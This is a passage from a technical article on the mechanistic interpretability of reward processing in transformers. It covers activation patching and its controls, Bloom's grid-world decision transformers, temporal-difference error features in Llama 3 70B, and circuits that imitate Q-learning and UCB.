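The same problem occurs inside the network. Suppose two heads each copy the reward to the token where the network chooses its action, and the network pulls the same lever again if either copy is 1. Patching one head from the rewarded run into the unrewarded run fully restores the rewarded run's behaviour. Patching that head in the opposite direction changes nothing, because the second head still copies the reward. An experimenter who patched only from the unrewarded run into the rewarded run, one head at a time, would conclude that neither head mattered.

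If the network needs both copies of the reward, the results reverse. Patching one copy from the rewarded run into the unrewarded run does nothing, while patching one copy from the unrewarded run into the rewarded run makes the network switch. Experimenters should therefore patch in both directions and patch groups of heads together. A later component may also compensate when an earlier one changes, which can hide the earlier component's normal role.

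#### Controls

Recent work on other kinds of model has developed controls that would also apply to reward. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) replaces the outputs of selected heads and requires the effect to exceed those of two control interventions. One patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the proposed circuit. The other uses activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, so any remaining effect can't depend on the particular tokens.

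On the two-lever machine, the second comparison would take the activation from an episode in which the *other* lever was pulled and rewarded. If the patched network again pulls the last lever from its own episode, the activation represents something like "that pull was rewarded". If the network pulls the lever from the other episode, the activation encodes the identity of the good lever, which an earlier layer has already computed from the reward.

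*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies models that process images and text. It patches each of 1,152 heads in turn on one set of prompt pairs, then tests the chosen heads once on a separate set. The separate set is needed because the largest of 1,152 random effects would typically be more than three standard deviations above the average. The paper's prompts also match token by token, which takes some care when rewards are text, since a longer number may take more tokens.

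Another of its patches changes the values that a head reads but keeps the attention weights from the target run. Applied to reward, this patch would distinguish a reward that changes these values from one that changes the attention weights, as in the two-token example.

### A one-layer decision transformer

Joseph Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, examined a policy small enough to analyze piece by piece. In the task, an agent on a grid can turn left, turn right or move forward. It gets a positive reward for reaching a green goal square and −1 for walking into a wall or one of several randomly moving obstacles. Bloom trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on this task, then trained a decision transformer on the good and bad episodes that the agent produced during training.

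The transformer has one layer with two attention heads, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. Its context contains only the current return-to-go and the current observation. Because it predicts the action from the observation's token, the two heads are the only route by which the requested return can affect the action. The model learned different behaviours for different requests:

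| Return-to-go | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | yes | yes | no |

The requested return clearly influences the policy, since changing it leads to different actions for the same observation. The exception is that a model asked for a return of −1 apparently never walked into a wall, even though doing so would have achieved that return.

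#### The direct route from the observation

Bloom removed the layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most transformers, so that each logit would be a sum of the components' contributions. He then measured how much each component raised the logit for moving forward relative to the logit for turning right. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

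This explains the behaviour with walls. The observation describes each square by numerical codes for its object and colour. For the square directly ahead, the weights add 0.27 × (object code) − 0.742 × (colour code) to the preference for moving forward:

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
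| goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

These contributions are the same whatever return the user requests. They push strongly against walls and weakly towards the goal. The contribution for an obstacle is slightly positive, so avoiding obstacles has to come from other components. (Other squares in view contribute too, so the sums are only a rough guide.)

#### Removing the heads and the MLP

Bloom replaced the output of each component with its mean and found similar results when he used zero. He illustrates the effects with three situations in which the intact model almost never moves forward:

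| Situation | Component removed | Probability of moving forward |
|---|---|---|
| return −1, goal ahead, approached from the top | head 0 | 0.48 |
| return 0.90, obstacle ahead | head 1 | 0.9 |
| return −1, goal ahead, approached from the left | MLP | 0.88 |

The first row shows why a component's own contribution can understate its effect. Removing head 0 took away its push against moving forward and also weakened the MLP's push in the same direction. The first and third rows together suggest that the model has no single "avoid the goal" component, since head 0 produces the avoidance from one side, while removing the MLP breaks it from the other side.

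According to Bloom, head 1 attends to the observation instead of the return when something is directly ahead. Attending to an obstacle or the goal reduces the preference for moving forward. Attending less to the return also reduces it, because the vector for a positive return points towards moving forward, with a strength of about 1.13 per unit of return. That figure describes the vector before the head transforms it, so the return's effect through the head could be different.

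Each head reads both the return and observation tokens, so removing one doesn't by itself show what the return contributes. A cleaner test would keep the observation fixed and copy one head's output from a run with a return of −1 into a run with a return of 0.90. The return can affect the action only through these two heads, so copying both outputs together must reproduce the whole difference in the action. Copying each output alone would show how much of that difference it accounts for.

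Bloom calls the findings a "proof of concept" rather than rigorous evidence. The model also has some odd features. An obstacle is coded as 6 and a goal as 8, so the model receives an obstacle as three quarters of a goal, and earlier versions avoided the goal as well as the obstacles. The model tends to move clockwise around the grid, for reasons Bloom didn't fully understand. The return it achieves roughly matches the requested return at −1, 0 and close to 1, but follows an S-shaped curve as the requested return rises.

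### Why a requested return is easier to isolate

Bloom could vary the target return freely because the experimenter supplies it. Nothing in the environment determines this target at the start of an episode, so it can't share a cause with the observation. A past reward, however, depends on events that the observation may already have recorded.

The training data also help, because a decision transformer learns from returns computed after the episode ended. An agent facing the goal might go on to reach it, hit an obstacle or run out of time, so the same observation can occur in training with returns of 0.9, −1 and 0. A lit lamp, however, never occurs with a reward of 0. A counterfactual target is therefore often similar to inputs from training, while a counterfactual past reward may be an input the network has never received.

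The advantage shrinks as the episode goes on, because the sequence of targets also records past rewards. Two edits can change the requested return and the past reward separately. Suppose the last two targets are 10 and 9, so the policy has just earned a reward of 1. Adding 5 to both gives 15 and 14, which raises the requested return and leaves the past reward at 1. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* applies this kind of shift to the whole context window. Changing only the earlier target, to 12, leaves the requested return at 9 and makes the past reward look like 3.

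Some requested returns still don't appear in Bloom's training data. No episode had a return between −1 and 0, and a return of exactly 1 was impossible because the reward for reaching the goal shrank with time.

#### Patching nine copies of the return

Bloom's follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, analyzes a new model, MemoryDT, with a longer context of nine time steps. The model has three layers with eight heads each. It observes a key or a ball at the start of a corridor and has to walk to the matching object at the other end. When Bloom requested a return of 0, it usually walked to the wrong object.

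The only reward in this task comes at the end, so the return-to-go is the same at every step and the context repeats it up to nine times. Changing one copy would create a sequence that never occurred in training, so Bloom changed them all. In one position, where the model was undecided at a return of 0, he compared two edits, measuring a logit difference in which negative values favour turning right:

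| Edit | Logit difference before | After |
|---|---|---|
| swap the key for a ball in the observation | −0.066 | −8.275 |
| change every return from 0 to 0.90 | −0.066 | −5.096 |

The second edit multiplied the odds of one action over the other by about 150, so in this position the policy uses the return as well as the observation. Patching then traced the first edit easily. Information about the object moved directly from the only observation that showed it to the token where the model chose its action.

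The second edit was harder to trace. Patching the MLP in layer 1 restored 0.87 of the difference, but patching the next MLP restored nothing. Bloom found this strange and wondered if he had made a mistake, but both results could be right. Patching an MLP's output tests only what that MLP adds, and layer 1's result may reach the output without going through the next MLP. Patching both MLPs together would help check this.

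MemoryDT also shows that a model can respond to a requested return without aiming for it. Two thirds of its training episodes came from an agent whose actions Bloom had made much more random, and these episodes failed more often. A low return was therefore a sign that the episode came from this agent. When Bloom requested a return of 0 and steered the model off its usual path, it gave weight to many actions, including useless ones such as dropping an object it wasn't carrying. This fits imitation of the more random agent better than a deliberate attempt to fail.

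### Prediction errors in a language model

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the effects of past rewards inside Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose language model with 80 layers. They were looking for the *temporal-difference error* (TD error), which many reinforcement learning algorithms use to update their estimates:

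δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Q is the estimated future reward for an action in a given state. The error is positive when the reward or the next state is better than expected.

In the first task, Llama plays 30 episodes in one prompt. In each episode, it chooses left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chooses again and receives points. The first choice never gives points directly, so a learner that considers only immediate rewards can't learn which first choice is better. Llama often found the best sequence of choices. A Q-learning model, which updates its estimates with the TD error, predicted Llama's choices better than a model that valued only immediate rewards.

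Demircan and colleagues searched the network's activity by training a *sparse autoencoder* on each layer. This second network rewrites the activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In layer 34, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. The correlation alone is moderate evidence, because it corresponds to about a third of the variance and the feature was the best match among thousands.

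Setting the TD feature to 0 before each choice made Llama perform significantly worse and choose less like Q-learning. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make its choices less like Q-learning. This control is useful because both edits replace the layer's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. However, a feature with almost no correlation may be less active, so a fairer control would match the two features for activity. Forcing the TD feature to −10 also made features in later layers track Q and the TD error less closely.

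#### Which part of the error comes from the reward

The TD error combines the latest reward with the value of the next state. After Llama's first choice the reward is always 0, so any TD error at that point comes from the fruit it reaches and from earlier payouts. A feature that matches the TD error is therefore not necessarily a reward feature. Demircan and colleagues also ran versions in which the payouts changed halfway through, and the feature jumped when the TD error did, which suggests that the reward text affects the feature. Editing one payout in an otherwise fixed prompt would test this directly.

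In a second task, Llama predicted the recorded moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid. Entering the goal gave a reward of +1, and any other move gave −1. Llama predicted the moves better with the true rewards than with random ones and, in later trials, better than with no rewards. Swapping the plus and minus signs had a smaller effect than removing the rewards. Llama could have been using the reward to identify the goal rather than treating positive rewards as good and negative ones as bad, since the goal is still the only square with a different reward after the swap.

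Demircan and colleagues then removed four features with correlations of at least 0.75 from four different layers. Llama's predictions became significantly worse, while removing four uncorrelated features had little effect on them.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 words and had to predict the next word. TD learning also works here if it predicts how often each word will appear in the future instead of how much reward will arrive. Features in Llama matched the resulting TD error too, with a correlation of up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a simple measure of surprise. So a TD-like feature may belong to a general prediction mechanism that uses rewards when the prompt contains them.

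Removing the feature in layer 64 that best matched the TD signal reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the highest possible accuracy was about 25%. The signal soon reappeared in later layers, possibly because they recomputed it or had another copy. Such recovery makes a single ablation hard to interpret. If the recovery had been more complete, accuracy might not have fallen, and the feature would have looked irrelevant.

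Demircan and colleagues list several limits. Each autoencoder works only for the task it was trained on, they studied one family of models, and they don't know which attention heads compute the error or update the estimates.

### From features to circuits

A *circuit* is a set of components whose combined computation explains a behaviour. To explain the effect of a past reward, a circuit would have to include the components that link the reward to the action that earned it, store the result and use it in a later choice.

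*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) proves, using hand-chosen weights, that a transformer can carry out one such computation. Attention first copies each reward to the token two places later, and the rest of the computation uses the copy. The proof doesn't show that training finds these weights, but it does give a reason to trace the reward layer by layer, because patching the original reward token would have no effect once the reward has been copied. Fang and Rajan's trained network also stored partial results in other tokens.

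Circuits are easier to check when researchers know what the network should be computing. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trains transformers to imitate three algorithms whose internal quantities can be calculated exactly, including Q-learning and UCB, the strategy for machines with several levers. The trained transformers' actions, reconstructed internal states and updates were all much closer to the algorithms' own than those of a random transformer. On longer episodes, the network imitating UCB held up better than the one imitating Q-learning, perhaps because UCB only has to keep running totals for each lever.

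A good reconstruction could still come partly from the actions, since an algorithm's choices reveal a lot about its earlier payouts. An experimenter can test this precisely by changing one past reward from 0 to 1 and leaving the recorded actions alone. The running total for that lever should rise by exactly 1, and the other totals should stay the same. Patching the internal state from the edited run into the original should then change the next choice if and only if UCB's choice would change.
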